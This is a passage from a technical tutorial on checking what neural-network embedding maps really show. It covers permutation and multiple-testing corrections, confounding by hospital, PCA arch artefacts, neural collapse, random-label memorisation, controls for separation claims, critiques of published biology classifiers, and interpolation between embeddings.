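Here $\bar s_g$ is the average score of the $n_g$ samples in group *g*, and $\bar s$ is the overall average. For a numerical field such as age, the analyst can use Spearman's rank correlation, which detects any steady rise or fall. To obtain a p-value, the analyst shuffles the field among the samples several thousand times and counts how often the shuffled data show an effect at least as large as the observed one. If patients supplied several samples each, the analyst should shuffle the field between patients rather than between individual samples.

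Testing five components against 12 fields takes 60 tests, and at the usual threshold of 0.05 about three would pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.00083. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *k* whose p-value is at most 0.05 × *k*/60, and accepts every result up to that rank. Under its assumptions, at most 5% of the accepted results should be false on average.

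The effect size matters more as the data set grows. With 45,000 samples, a correlation of 0.01 has a p-value of about 0.03 before correction but explains only 0.01% of the variance.

### Cell nuclei in order of time

*Supervised and unsupervised deep learning-based approaches for studying DNA replication spatiotemporal dynamics* (Ng-Kee-Kwong, Philps and colleagues, 2025) uses embeddings to study how mouse stem cells copy their DNA. A cell copies its DNA during S phase, and different parts of the nucleus do so at different times. The researchers labelled newly copied DNA with a fluorescent marker and sorted 858 nuclei by hand into five classes: early, early-mid, mid, mid-late and late. A ResNet-50 image classifier trained on these classes reached 80.8% accuracy on the test nuclei.

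PCA of the last hidden layer arranged the 858 nuclei in a gradient from early to late, and the obvious name for this gradient is progress through S phase. The training labels were five unordered categories, so they gave the network no explicit information about sequence.

The network could have found the order more simply, by measuring visual similarity. The researchers assigned a nucleus to early-mid when it had features of both early and mid, and did the same for mid-late, so images in these classes resemble those in the classes on either side and would fall between them. The order is real, but part of it comes from how the classes were defined. About four fifths of the plotted nuclei had also been used to train or tune the network, and the colours in the plot show the classes the network predicted, not those assigned by hand. A rank correlation between the hand-assigned stage and the score,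 for the test nuclei alone, would have been a stronger test.

This objection applies only partly to a second network, which learned from 16,197 nuclei without stage labels, so the mixed classes could not have shaped its embeddings. When the researchers mapped 45,128 nuclei with it, a gradient appeared again, though it was clearest after they enlarged a crowded part of the plot. The colours in the plot still came from the first network.

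The researchers next recorded the state of the gene *Rif1*, which helps control the timing of DNA copying. Neither network had been given this metadata. They treated cells so that some lost the gene's function, and compared the share of nuclei beyond a cut-off on each component before and after treatment. The table gives the uncorrected p-values for the second network.

| Cells after treatment | First component | Second component |
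|---|---|---|
| Normal *Rif1* | 8.2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.15 |
| One working copy | 0.024 | 5.2 × 10⁻²³ |
| Only a mutant copy | 0.59 | 3.0 × 10⁻²³ |
| No *Rif1* | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

Cells without *Rif1* are known to copy DNA at more sites at once, while all three altered types have an unusual spatial pattern. Ng-Kee-Kwong and colleagues therefore speculate that the first component could reflect the number of copying sites and the second could reflect their arrangement. The first network's class predictions had not shown the effect of having only one working copy of *Rif1*, so the embeddings contained information that the five classes did not.

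The control cells cast some doubt on the first component's name, because treatment shifted that component even though their *Rif1* was normal. The researchers note that the shift was much smaller than in cells without *Rif1*, and suggest that DNA damage from an enzyme activated by the treatment may have caused it. The tiny p-value reflects the large number of nuclei as much as the size of the change. A Bonferroni correction for the eight tests would lower the threshold to 0.00625, so the result of 0.024 would no longer be significant. Counting the sites in each nucleus and correlating that number with the first component would test the proposed name directly.

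### Race, sex and hospital

In medical images, the metadata fields that most need testing are often ones the network should ignore. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, examined networks trained on two public collections of chest X-rays. They applied PCA to the penultimate-layer features of test images. They then compared the scores of different groups with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which measure the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and corrected for the number of tests. In the disease-detection network, the leading component separated the images by disease far more clearly than by race or sex.

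This is reassuring about the main direction of the map, but other components may still carry information about race and sex. Glocker and colleagues also found that predicting a characteristic from a network's features does not establish that the network uses it for diagnosis.

Foundation models for pathology encode microscope images of tissue, and their embeddings can reflect the medical centre an image came from as well as its biology. Medical centres stain and scan tissue differently, which leaves a recognisable signature in the images. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) evaluated the embeddings of ten public models using a robustness index, which compares how strongly an image's neighbours share its biology with how strongly they share its medical centre. Only one model scored above 1, the point at which biology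 outweighs the centre, and it did so only slightly.

The embedding maps were organised more by medical centre than by biology, and the centre was easier to predict than the type of cancer. Classifiers built on the embeddings also tended to confuse images of different cancers from the same centre. A reader who saw only a map coloured by cancer type could easily have missed the centre's influence. Later that year, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues extended the comparison to 20 models in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* and found robustness deficits in all of them.

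### When hospital and disease coincide

A small example shows how a hospital difference can pass for a disease difference. Suppose a component responds only to the hospital's scanner, and the study includes 200 patients:

| | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 90 patients, average score +1 | 10 patients, average score +1 |
| Hospital B | 10 patients, average score −1 | 90 patients, average score −1 |

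The diseased patients have an average score of (90 − 10)/100 = +0.8, and the healthy patients average −0.8. A plot coloured by disease would show two fairly distinct groups, and a test would give a very small p-value. But within each hospital, diseased and healthy patients have the same average, so disease explains none of the variation in score once we know the hospital.

The network has every incentive to learn such a component. A classifier that recognised only the hospital would get 90% of these patients right.

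To correct for this, the analyst can compare the classes within each hospital or fit a regression that includes both disease and hospital. For a p-value, the analyst shuffles the disease labels among patients from the same hospital, which preserves the imbalance between hospitals. The test depends on the 20 patients in the two small cells. If scores within each cell have a standard deviation of 1, the combined estimate of the disease difference has a margin of error of about ±0.46, so the analyst could miss a modest true effect. If hospital A had sent only diseased patients and hospital B only healthy ones, no calculation could separate the effect of disease from that of hospital. The analyst would have to find diseased patients from B or healthy ones from A.

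### A curve that comes from smoothness

Tables with one row per time step invite a different mistake. Imagine a layer with a great many neurons, each of which drifts up and down at random over 50 time steps, independently of all the others. There is no shared process to discover. Nevertheless, if *t* runs from 0 at the first step to 1 at the last, the first two PCA scores approximately follow

$$s_1(t) \propto \cos(\pi t), \qquad s_2(t) \propto \cos(2\pi t) = 2\cos^2(\pi t) - 1$$

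The second score is a quadratic function of the first, so the 50 points trace an arch. The first component's expected share of the variance is close to 6/π² ≈ 61%, and the second's is close to a quarter of that, 15%. An analyst might well interpret the arch as a system that leaves its starting state, reaches a turning point and settles somewhere else, and take the three quarters of the variance that the two components explain as evidence.

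The arch arises because each time step resembles its neighbours. Slow waves capture the most variance in any such series, whatever produced it. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) shows that smoothness and shifts in timing can each produce oscillating components from data that do not oscillate. Blooms that occur on different days in different participants would be such shifts. Ordinary cross-validation does not reveal the problem, because held-out data are just as smooth.

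A better check is to run PCA on comparison data that keep the smoothness but remove any coordination between neurons. Such data can be made by shifting each neuron's series by a different random number of steps, wrapping the end round to the beginning. If the resulting arch looks much the same and explains a similar share of the variance, the original arch is not evidence of a process. It also helps to plot the activations, because a real turning point should be visible in at least some neurons. Similarity between successive time steps could not have created the order of the cell nuclei, because each was a separate cell photographed once.

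### Describing the difference between two groups

In the methods so far, the analyst looks at the samples and thinks of a name. Other methods search the input features for whatever distinguishes one part of a map from another. The simplest subtracts the average input of one group of samples from that of another, but the difference may involve hundreds of features.

Plumb, Terhorst and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations*, look for a short list of changes that would move one group onto another. They call this a global counterfactual explanation, because the same change applies to every sample in the group. If *r* maps an input to its position on the map, the method finds a shift **δ** that minimises

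$$\lVert r(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_A + \boldsymbol\delta) - \bar r_B\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\boldsymbol\delta\rVert_1$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_A$ is the average input of group A and $\bar r_B$ is the average position of group B. The penalty sets most entries of **δ** to zero. Correctness is the share of shifted A samples that land close to a real B sample, and coverage is the share of B samples that have a shifted A sample close by. If B is more spread out than A, one shift can achieve high correctness but poor coverage.

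With several groups, separate searches could produce contradictory shifts. The algorithm therefore learns each group's shift from a single reference group and computes the shift between any two groups by subtraction, $\boldsymbol\delta_{A\to B} = \boldsymbol\delta_B - \boldsymbol\delta_A$. Going from A to B and then to C then gives the same total change as going directly from A to C.

Plumb and colleagues tested this on a map of single cells. The difference in average gene activity between two groups had many hundreds of nonzero entries. The 250 largest entries alone did not reliably move cells from one group to the other, but 250 changes selected by their algorithm did. In heart disease data, the algorithm found that the moderate-risk and high-risk groups differed by sex, with men in the first and women in the second. An analyst who had named the difference between these groups "severity"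 would have missed this more basic difference.

They also simulated groups that depended on two variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and added a variable $x_4$ that was almost a copy of $x_1$. For one pair of groups, the averages differed by about −1.02 for $x_1$ and −1.03 for $x_4$. The algorithm gave −1.09 and −0.001, respectively, and the researchers conclude that it identified the causal structure. That conclusion seems too strong, because the algorithm finds inputs that move points on the map and would select the copy if the map responded more strongly to it. It identifies what the map depends on, which may not be what causes the groups in the world.

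The method needs a differentiable function from inputs to positions. A network followed by sparse PCA provides one, but standard t-SNE and UMAP maps do not. The method could also find tiny, meaningless changes that move an input's position, much as adversarial examples change an image's classification. Plumb and colleagues intend the sparsity and consistency requirements to discourage such solutions.

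Stresec and Gonçalves (2026), in *LAVA*, explain maps without using the function that produced them. Their method covers a map with overlapping neighbourhoods and calculates, within each, how strongly every pair of input features is correlated. It then looks for modules, which are patterns of correlation that recur in different places. With $P_{im}$ for the presence of module *m* in neighbourhood *i*, and $M_{mj}$ for the strength of feature pair *j* in that module, the reconstructed correlation is

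$$\hat C_{ij} = \max_m P_{im}M_{mj}$$

LAVA takes the maximum because summing correlations is not meaningful. On a map of handwritten digits, one module appeared among the 3s, 5s and 8s and another among the 4s, 7s and 9s, so the modules linked regions whose digits share parts of their shapes. LAVA does not examine the network, so it describes the data behind the arrangement and may include features that the network does not use. It also needs plenty of data. Stresec and Gonçalves used neighbourhoods of 3,000 digits or 500 cells, and a map of 500 participants would have only one neighbourhood of 500.

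The main biological example is a map of about 225,000 kidney cells, described by the activity of 1,000 genes. Cells from healthy and diseased donors did not form visibly separate clusters on the map, but the presence of one module correlated at 0.28 with the share of cells from donors with chronic kidney disease. Genes involved in processes that earlier research had linked to the disease, such as the response to DNA damage, were also over-represented in the module.

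A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variance. The reported p-value is below 0.01, but the neighbourhoods overlap and many cells come from the same donor, so there are far fewer independent observations than neighbourhoods. More than 40 of the module's 50 leading genes lie on the X chromosome, and the rest cluster near one end of chromosome 1. Donor sex, or a technical effect related to gene position, could produce such a list even if kidney disease were not involved. Comparing diseased and healthy donors of the same sex would be a sensible next test.

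## Comparing class separation with the raw data

Researchers often plot the raw data beside the embeddings. When the classes overlap in the first plot and separate in the second, the network may have found a distinction that was hard to see in the raw data. But a change of units can produce the same difference between the plots, and so can a network that has memorised its training samples.

### Making the comparison fair

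The maps of the embeddings and the raw data should show the same samples, none of which the network was trained on. The raw data should be exactly the network's input. For example, if the network receives the logarithms of species abundances but the raw map uses the untransformed abundances, a few common species would dominate the raw map, and part of the apparent improvement would come from the logarithm.

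The analyst should also standardise the columns of both tables or of neither, use the same projection method and keep the same number of components. In sparse PCA, if both tables have standardised columns and the same number of rows, the same `alpha` in scikit-learn removes loadings below roughly the same correlation. But raw columns are often noisier, so the same penalty can set every loading in the raw components to zero and leave the embedding components intact. Running ordinary PCA on both tables shows whether the penalty caused a difference in class separation.

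The comparison is still unequal because the network was trained on the class labels, while PCA of the raw data does not use them. A third panel can correct for this. The analyst fits a linear classifier to the raw data of the training samples, then plots the held-out samples with the classifier's score on one axis and the first raw component on the other. If the classes separate in this panel, the raw data already contained a simple distinction that the PCA plot did not show.

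Cross-validation trains a separate network for each split of the data. Neuron 3 in one network need not correspond to neuron 3 in another, so embeddings from different networks cannot share a map. The analyst can draw one map per network and average the measurements across networks.

### Three measures of separation

It is hard to judge by eye how far two clouds of several hundred points overlap, so each map needs numbers beside it. Silhouette width compares a sample's distance to its own class with its distance to the nearest other class:

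$$s(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}$$

Here $a(i)$ is the average distance from sample *i* to the other members of its class, and $b(i)$ is the smallest average distance from sample *i* to the members of any other class. A sample with *a* = 2 and *b* = 5 has a silhouette of 0.6. The silhouette of a map is the average over all samples. It approaches 1 for tight, distant classes and is near 0 for classes that overlap completely.

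The average silhouette suits classes that each form one compact group. In Sankaran's simulation, each diagnosis consists of 12 scattered clusters, so the average could be near 0 even if every cluster were well separated from its neighbours.

The average silhouette also falls as the number of columns grows. For example, two classes in a plane, with means 4 apart and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, have an average silhouette of about 0.56. Adding 98 columns of noise with the same standard deviation lowers it to about 0.04, although the best flat boundary still classifies 97.7% of samples correctly. A raw table with 7,200 columns is therefore at a disadvantage against embeddings with 64, even if both contain the same information.

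Nearest-neighbour accuracy works better for scattered clusters. The analyst predicts each sample's class from the majority among its *k* nearest neighbours and counts the correct predictions. (Rauber and colleagues used a similar measure, the share of neighbours in the same class.) It doesn't measure the gap between classes, so two classes that almost touch can score as well as two that lie far apart. It also depends on the number of samples and the balance between classes. If 90% of the samples are healthy and position is unrelated to health, a single nearest neighbour still predicts the correct class 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Calculating the accuracy for each class and averaging the results corrects for this imbalance.

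To measure linear-probe accuracy, the analyst fits a linear classifier to some samples and tests it on others. The result indicates whether a flat boundary can separate the classes, but misses separation that needs a curved boundary, such as a disc inside a ring. Testing on separate samples is essential because a linear classifier can separate *n* samples in general position under any labelling if the table has at least *n* − 1 columns. A probe can therefore fit 375 samples perfectly in a table of 7,200 columns without learning anything that applies to new samples.

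A probe on the raw data should be trained with the same labels as the network. The network's output head is already a trained linear classifier on the penultimate layer, so the network's accuracy on held-out samples is the natural figure to compare with the probe's. In Sankaran's study with 500 participants, accuracy was 78.0% for the raw data and 86.4% for the network.

All three measures are worth computing twice, once with every column and once with only the two plotted scores. If the values are much lower with the two scores, the projection has lost a distinction that is present in the full table.

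### A network that only changes a scale

A pair of maps can be badly misleading. Suppose, for example, that two classes of equal size have three unrelated features. The first two are nuisance features with variances of 25 and 16 and the same distribution in both classes. The third has a mean of −1 in one class and +1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each class.

The third feature decides everything. A threshold at 0 lies five standard deviations from each class mean, so if the feature is normally distributed within each class, the threshold errs about once in 3.5 million samples. But the feature's total variance is only 1² + 0.2² = 1.04. The covariance matrix is

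$$\Sigma_{\text{raw}} = \begin{pmatrix}25 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 16 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1.04\end{pmatrix}$$

and the top two components are simply the two nuisance features. They explain 97.5% of the variance, and the classes overlap completely in the plot.

Now suppose a network multiplies the third feature by 10 and leaves the others unchanged. The class means move to −10 and +10, the standard deviation within each class becomes 2, and the feature's variance becomes 104. The third feature is now the first component, with 72% of the variance, and the plot shows two separate groups. The threshold is still five standard deviations from each mean, so its error rate has not changed.

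The table gives approximate values for 500 samples, using one nearest neighbour and normal distributions.

| Measure | Raw data, all features | Raw data, plotted plane | Network, all features | Network, plotted plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette width | 0.04 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | 98% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear-probe accuracy | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Multiplying the third feature by 10 raises the silhouette from 0.04 to 0.6 even when all the features are used, so computing it in the full space does not remove the effect of scale. Nearest-neighbour accuracy barely changes with 500 samples, but with 50 it would start at a little over 80%, because samples would have fewer close neighbours of their own class. Only the probe in the full space gives the same result before and after the rescaling, because a linear classifier can divide its weight on the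 third feature by 10.

Standardising the columns of both tables would have shown that they differ only in scale. A feature and ten times that feature become the same column, so the two maps would be identical. They might not separate the classes, though. With three uncorrelated columns of equal variance, the variance is the same in every direction, so chance correlations in the sample would determine the PCA axes.

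The second map is still useful to an analyst who does not know which feature matters, because it shows which one the network amplifies. The first map is not evidence that the classes were mixed in the raw data.

When a network does more than rescale the data, the probe's accuracy on held-out samples can rise along with the silhouette. Suppose two features each take values near −1 or +1, and the class depends on whether their signs agree. The samples form four groups at the corners of a square, with opposite corners in the same class. No flat boundary can classify more than three of the four groups correctly, so a probe on the raw data does poorly, although nearest-neighbour accuracy is high. A network that computes the product of the two features makes the classes separable by a single threshold. Both measures then rise, which justifies the claim that the network has made the classes easier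 to separate.

### Why training samples separate

The training loss keeps pushing samples apart even after the network has classified them all correctly. With two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss for one sample is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right)$$

where *m* is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other. The prediction is correct as soon as *m* is above 0. But the loss is 0.64 at *m* = 0.1 and 0.007 at *m* = 5, so further training can still reduce it by moving the sample away from the boundary.

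Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured where this leads. They trained three families of image classifier on seven standard datasets, continuing long after the training error had reached zero or nearly so, a stage they call the terminal phase of training. Four things happened in the last-layer activations of the training images:

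1. The activations of each class drew together around the class average, so variation within classes became negligible.
2. The class averages moved to equal distances from the overall average and made equal angles with each other, as far apart as possible. Two classes end up at opposite points, and three at the corners of an equilateral triangle.
3. The weight vectors of the output head came to point in the same directions as the class averages.
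4. The network's decision came to match a simple rule, which is to pick the class with the nearest average.

Papyan and colleagues named this pattern neural collapse. If collapse were complete in a network with two classes, the training embeddings would occupy two points and the first principal component would explain all their variance. Sankaran found that the top two components captured a larger share of the variance in the embeddings than in the raw data. Partial collapse would be enough to cause this, so the finding adds little to the evidence from class separation.

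With ten classes, complete collapse leaves nine directions of equal variance. The first two components then explain only 22% of the variance, and tiny differences determine which two directions rank first. Some classes may appear close together on the map even though they are perfectly separate in the full space.

Collapse on the training samples need not extend to new ones. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured collapse by dividing the average squared distance of samples from their class average by the average squared distance of the class averages from the overall average. A ratio of zero means full collapse. When they trained the image classifier ResNet18 on the ten-category CIFAR-10 photographs, the ratio approached zero on the training set but not on the test set. They found the same gap in every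 combination of network and dataset they tried, although in some even the training images did not collapse completely.

Analysts can compute this ratio for their own network separately on the training and held-out samples. If the training ratio is far smaller, a map of the training samples will make the classes look much better separated than the network's performance on new data warrants.

Training images can even cluster more tightly in a worse network. When Hui and colleagues increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the test images clustered more tightly around their class averages, but the training images clustered less tightly. They caution that they stopped training at a finite point, and would expect the training images to collapse onto their class averages at every sample size if training continued indefinitely.

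Strong collapse also removes detail that an analyst may want. In another experiment, Hui and colleagues trained a network to separate animals from objects, then retrained it to recognise the eight kinds of animal and object. The more the training embeddings had collapsed when retraining began, the lower the final accuracy. In the microbiome study, complete collapse would put all the healthy training participants at a single point and erase any gradual change among them.

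The pattern is less dependable than the word "collapse" suggests. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) describes it as a matter of degree that begins before the terminal phase, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that it depends on the loss, the optimisation and the size of the network relative to the data. Hui and colleagues point out that there is no reason to expect collapse in a model trained for less than one pass through its data, which is relevant to large language models. Sankaran's network was trained for 70 passes through data from 375 participants.

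A network can separate its training classes even when the labels are meaningless. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained several networks without changing any other settings. A small version of the Inception classifier fitted 100% of the random training labels but scored 9.78% on test images, no better than guessing among ten categories. With the true labels, it also reached 100% on the training images and scored 85.75% on the test images. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

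Such networks have linear heads, so flat boundaries must separate even these meaningless classes in the training embeddings. A map of those embeddings coloured by label could therefore look impressive.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with two layers and 2*n* + *d* parameters can fit any labelling of *n* samples with *d* features. For 375 participants with 7,200 abundances each, that is 7,950 parameters. Sankaran's transformer is a different kind of network, but with GPT-2's usual proportions its six layers would have about 1.5 million parameters. One of the CIFAR-10 networks failed to fit random labels when Zhang and colleagues added a penalty on large weights, so not every network can memorise them. Learning theory still has not resolved why networks with so much capacity do well on real labels, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses the random-label result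 to present this puzzle.

### Controls for a map

Held-out samples are the most important control, because the network cannot have memorised their labels. If their classes separate, the network has learned a pattern that carries over to new samples from the same source. Metadata are needed to tell whether that pattern reflects the disease or the hospital.

An untrained network with random weights shows how much separation comes from the architecture and the pooling. Its embeddings should go through the same later steps as the trained network's, and the analyst should repeat the test with several sets of random weights. Random layers can keep much of the structure of their inputs, as Rauber and colleagues' digit maps showed. If the network uses batch normalisation, the averages and variances stored in PyTorch before training are the default values of 0 and 1, so `model.eval()` in effect leaves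 the activations unnormalised. Passing the training data through in training mode first, without updating the weights, replaces these defaults with realistic values.

A network trained on shuffled labels shows how much separation the training procedure creates when there is nothing to learn. The analyst shuffles the labels among the training samples, keeps the architecture and settings, and trains until the network fits the shuffled labels about as well as the original network fitted the real ones. This may take more passes through the data. Suppose the average silhouettes came out as follows:

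| Network | Training samples, coloured by the labels used in training | Held-out samples, coloured by true class |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on real labels | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Trained on shuffled labels | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Untrained | 0.02 for the real labels | 0.02 |

The 0.80 is then very weak evidence, since a network trained on meaningless labels scores nearly as high. The 0.35 deserves attention because it is far above both controls.

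The shuffled-label network may do better than the untrained one on held-out samples, as in this example. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that such networks still learn properties of the inputs. Starting later training from one of these networks helped in some settings and hurt in others, where the later layers had specialised too much. The shuffled-label control therefore includes whatever a network can learn from the inputs alone, so it is a stricter comparison than random weights.

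Comparing the network with a simple model on hand-made features tests a different objection, that someone with some knowledge of the subject could have separated the classes without a deep network. In Sankaran's study, a regression on the trend and curvature of each species was slightly more accurate than the transformer. A map of the regression's inputs would have been a useful third panel.

Shuffling the class labels tests whether the separation could be due to chance. The test is the same as for metadata fields, with class as the field and the average silhouette of the held-out samples as the effect size. It takes seconds because the network and the positions of the samples stay fixed. It isn't meaningful for the training samples, because their labels helped to determine their positions. Even a network trained on random labels would produce a tiny p-value for those labels.

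A permutation test shows only whether position is related to class, and the raw data would often pass it too. To compare the two tables, the analyst needs a paired test on the same held-out samples. Suppose that, of 125 people, 18 are classified correctly only by the network and 8 only by the raw-data probe. The network's accuracy is then 8 percentage points higher. But if the two were equally good, each of these 26 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one. A split at least this uneven would then occur about 8% of the time, so the evidence is weaker than the 8-point gap suggests.

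### The super-enhancer classifier

Two published comparisons from biology show what happens when some of these controls are missing. *EnsembleSE* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds a classifier that uses only the DNA sequence to tell super-enhancers from typical enhancers. Super-enhancers are stretches of DNA that drive high activity in nearby genes. One part of the classifier is a deep network whose inputs come from DNA2vec, a method that assigns a vector to each short string of DNA letters. The researchers cut each sequence into three segments and, within each segment, summed the vectors separately for strings of four, five and six letters, which gives 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 numbers per sequence.

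They applied ordinary PCA to these inputs and to the output of a later layer, separately for human and mouse sequences. They describe super-enhancers and typical enhancers as "completely mixed together" in the inputs and as two relatively distinct clusters in the later layer, and conclude that the network can accurately distinguish the two.

Their own results show that the classes were much less mixed in the inputs than the map suggests. In an earlier experiment, they trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the same kind of DNA2vec features. It was close to 78% accurate on human sequences and above 77% on mouse sequences, compared with 50% for guessing on balanced data. They don't say whether its boundary was flat or curved, so it may not count as a linear probe. Either way, the inputs held a good deal of class information that the top two components missed, as in the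 three-feature example.

The clean separation in the later layer is also hard to reconcile with the classifier's accuracy on independent test sequences. The full classifier, which combines the deep network with two simpler models, was right for 74.6% of human sequences and 78.2% of mouse sequences. If the deep network alone did about as well, it misclassified roughly a quarter of the human sequences. The article doesn't identify the plotted samples, but training sequences would explain the separation.

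He and colleagues report only accuracy for simple models on hand-made features. These features are counts of every three-letter string, weighted by a physical property of the letters. In validation tests, the best single model reached 77.6% for humans and 77.3% for mice. The chosen combination with the deep network reached 78.6% and 78.1%, a gain of about one percentage point, which is far smaller than a reader would expect from the pair of maps.

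### MIOSTONE

Jiang, Aton and colleagues (2025) checked their maps more thoroughly in *Modeling microbiome-trait associations with taxonomy-adaptive neural networks*. Their network, MIOSTONE, predicts disease from the abundances of gut microbes. Each internal unit represents a taxonomic group, such as a genus or family, and receives input only from the groups directly below it in the taxonomy.

One task was to distinguish two forms of inflammatory bowel disease, Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. The smaller dataset has 174 patients and 5,287 types of microbe, and the larger has 1,158 patients and 10,614 types. In a PCA map of the raw abundances, the two diseases were mixed. They separated much better in maps of MIOSTONE's internal representations, even at the species level, the lowest of the three levels that Jiang and colleagues examined. Silhouette values were also higher for MIOSTONE's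 representations.

They then repeated the projection with an untrained MIOSTONE network and found no separation. This is a good control, because a network wired according to biological relationships might have separated the patients even before training. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the representations depend on the data and capture signatures of each disease.

The untrained network supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. A network that had memorised the diagnoses would also separate its training patients after training but not before. Memorisation is a serious possibility because each patient has thousands of measurements and, with five-fold cross-validation on 174 patients, each network trains on only about 139 of them. The article doesn't specify whether the plotted patients were held out. It also doesn't specify whether the silhouettes were computed from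 the plotted plane or the full representation, which can make a large difference.

Three of the competing networks, including a plain one with no biological structure, struggled to separate the two diseases in their last layers, which hints that the maps do not simply show memorised labels. If all the networks had fitted their training patients perfectly and the maps showed those patients, we would expect these three to separate the diseases more clearly. The maps may show held-out patients, these networks may not have fitted the data, or the top two components may have missed the separation. The comparison also uses MIOSTONE's family level, several steps below its output, but the last layers of the other networks, so it mixes differences between networks with differences in depth.

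Jiang and colleagues compared MIOSTONE's predictions with those of several simpler models on held-out patients in ten datasets, three of them simulated. The strongest competitor was XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, which did better than MIOSTONE on three datasets and worse on six. They also included a linear support vector machine, which amounts to a linear probe on the raw data. Its result for the bowel-disease patients would have been the most useful number to print beside the map of the raw data.

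The table lists what the two articles report.

| Control | Super-enhancer classifier | MIOSTONE |
|---|---|---|
| Number for the separation | None | Silhouette, space not stated |
| Held-out samples on the map | Not stated | Not stated |
| Untrained network | No | Yes, no separation |
| Network trained on shuffled labels | No | No |
| Simple models | Yes, for accuracy only | Yes, for prediction only |
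| Label permutation | No | No |

Most of the gaps would take little time to fill. Jiang and colleagues report that even the slowest of the biologically structured networks trains in minutes on datasets of this size, so they could have trained one on shuffled diagnoses in about the same time.

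## Interpolating between two samples

Two separate clusters in a projection show that the classes differ, but not what changes from one class to the other. To study that change, an analyst can choose two samples, compute a series of points between their embeddings, and examine how the network processes each point or what input would produce it. However, the shape of the path and the tool used to display it can both create patterns that the network never learned.

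### Computing the path

A path can start in any layer. *Manifold Mixup* (2018) uses a convenient notation, in which $g_k$ is the part of the network up to layer *k* and $f_k$ is the rest, so the output for an input **x** is $f_k(g_k(\mathbf{x}))$. The procedure is:

1. Choose the pairs before looking at any paths. Twenty random pairs within each class and 20 across classes are a reasonable start. Use held-out samples that the network classifies correctly.
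2. Compute $\mathbf{z}_a = g_k(\mathbf{x}_a)$ and $\mathbf{z}_b = g_k(\mathbf{x}_b)$ for each pair.
3. Compute $\mathbf{z}(t) = (1-t)\,\mathbf{z}_a + t\,\mathbf{z}_b$ for values of *t* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05.
4. Run the remaining layers on each point and record the logits and the predicted class.
5. Check that the outputs at *t* = 0 and *t* = 1 match the network's ordinary outputs for the two samples.

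```python
with torch.no_grad():
    H_a, H_b = first_layers(x_a), first_layers(x_b)    # each 1 x 50 x 64
    ts = torch.linspace(0, 1, 21)
    logits = torch.cat([remaining_layers((1 - t) * H_a + t * H_b) for t in ts])
```

In a transformer, the analyst has to mix the full representations, here two 50 × 64 arrays of activations, because the remaining layers can't take a pooled vector as input. Averaging over the time steps is linear, so the pooled points still lie on a straight line in the map.

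Pairs from different classes should match on metadata such as hospital where possible, so that the path does not mix disease with other differences. Pairs from the same class show how much the outputs vary along a path when the diagnosis stays the same.

### A straight line in the penultimate layer

The penultimate layer is the obvious place to start, but the network's output along a path there contains almost no information. For a linear head with weights **w** and constant *b*,

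$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}(t) + b = (1-t)\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}_a + b) + t\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}_b + b)$$

because the two shares of *b* add up to *b*. The logit therefore moves in a straight line from its value for one sample to its value for the other.

Suppose a network with a single logit for disease gives −3 for sample *a* and 1 for sample *b*. The logit along the path is −3 + 4*t*, which reaches zero at *t* = 0.75, so the predicted class flips there. The probability of disease is $1/(1+e^{-\text{logit}})$. The last row of the table gives the logits for a path from an earlier layer of an imaginary network, with the same end values.

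| *t* | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, path from the penultimate layer | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of disease | 0.047 | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.731 |
| Logit, path from an earlier layer | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 1 |

The two endpoint logits completely determine the probability curve, so any network with the same two logits would give exactly the same curve, even one trained on shuffled labels. The smooth rise in probability is therefore not evidence that the network represents disease as a matter of degree.

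The endpoint logits also determine which classes a path passes through. If the network assigns both samples to class A, the logit of A exceeds every other logit at both ends. Each of these differences changes linearly, so it stays positive in between, and the network predicts A along the whole path. A path between two classes can pass through a third. For example, if the logit of A falls from 3 to −1, that of C rises from −1 to 3, and that of B stays at 1.5, the network predicts B in the middle, where the logits of A and C are both 1.

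When the interpolation is done in an earlier layer, the remaining nonlinear steps can bend the curve. In the table's last row, an activation *h* rises from 0 to 4 along the path, and the rest of the network computes −3 + 4 × max(0, *h* − 3). The logit stays at −3 for the first three quarters of the path and then climbs steeply, so the class flips at about *t* = 0.94. The analyst can see from this curve, but not from the endpoints alone, that the network's output is insensitive to most of the change between these two samples.

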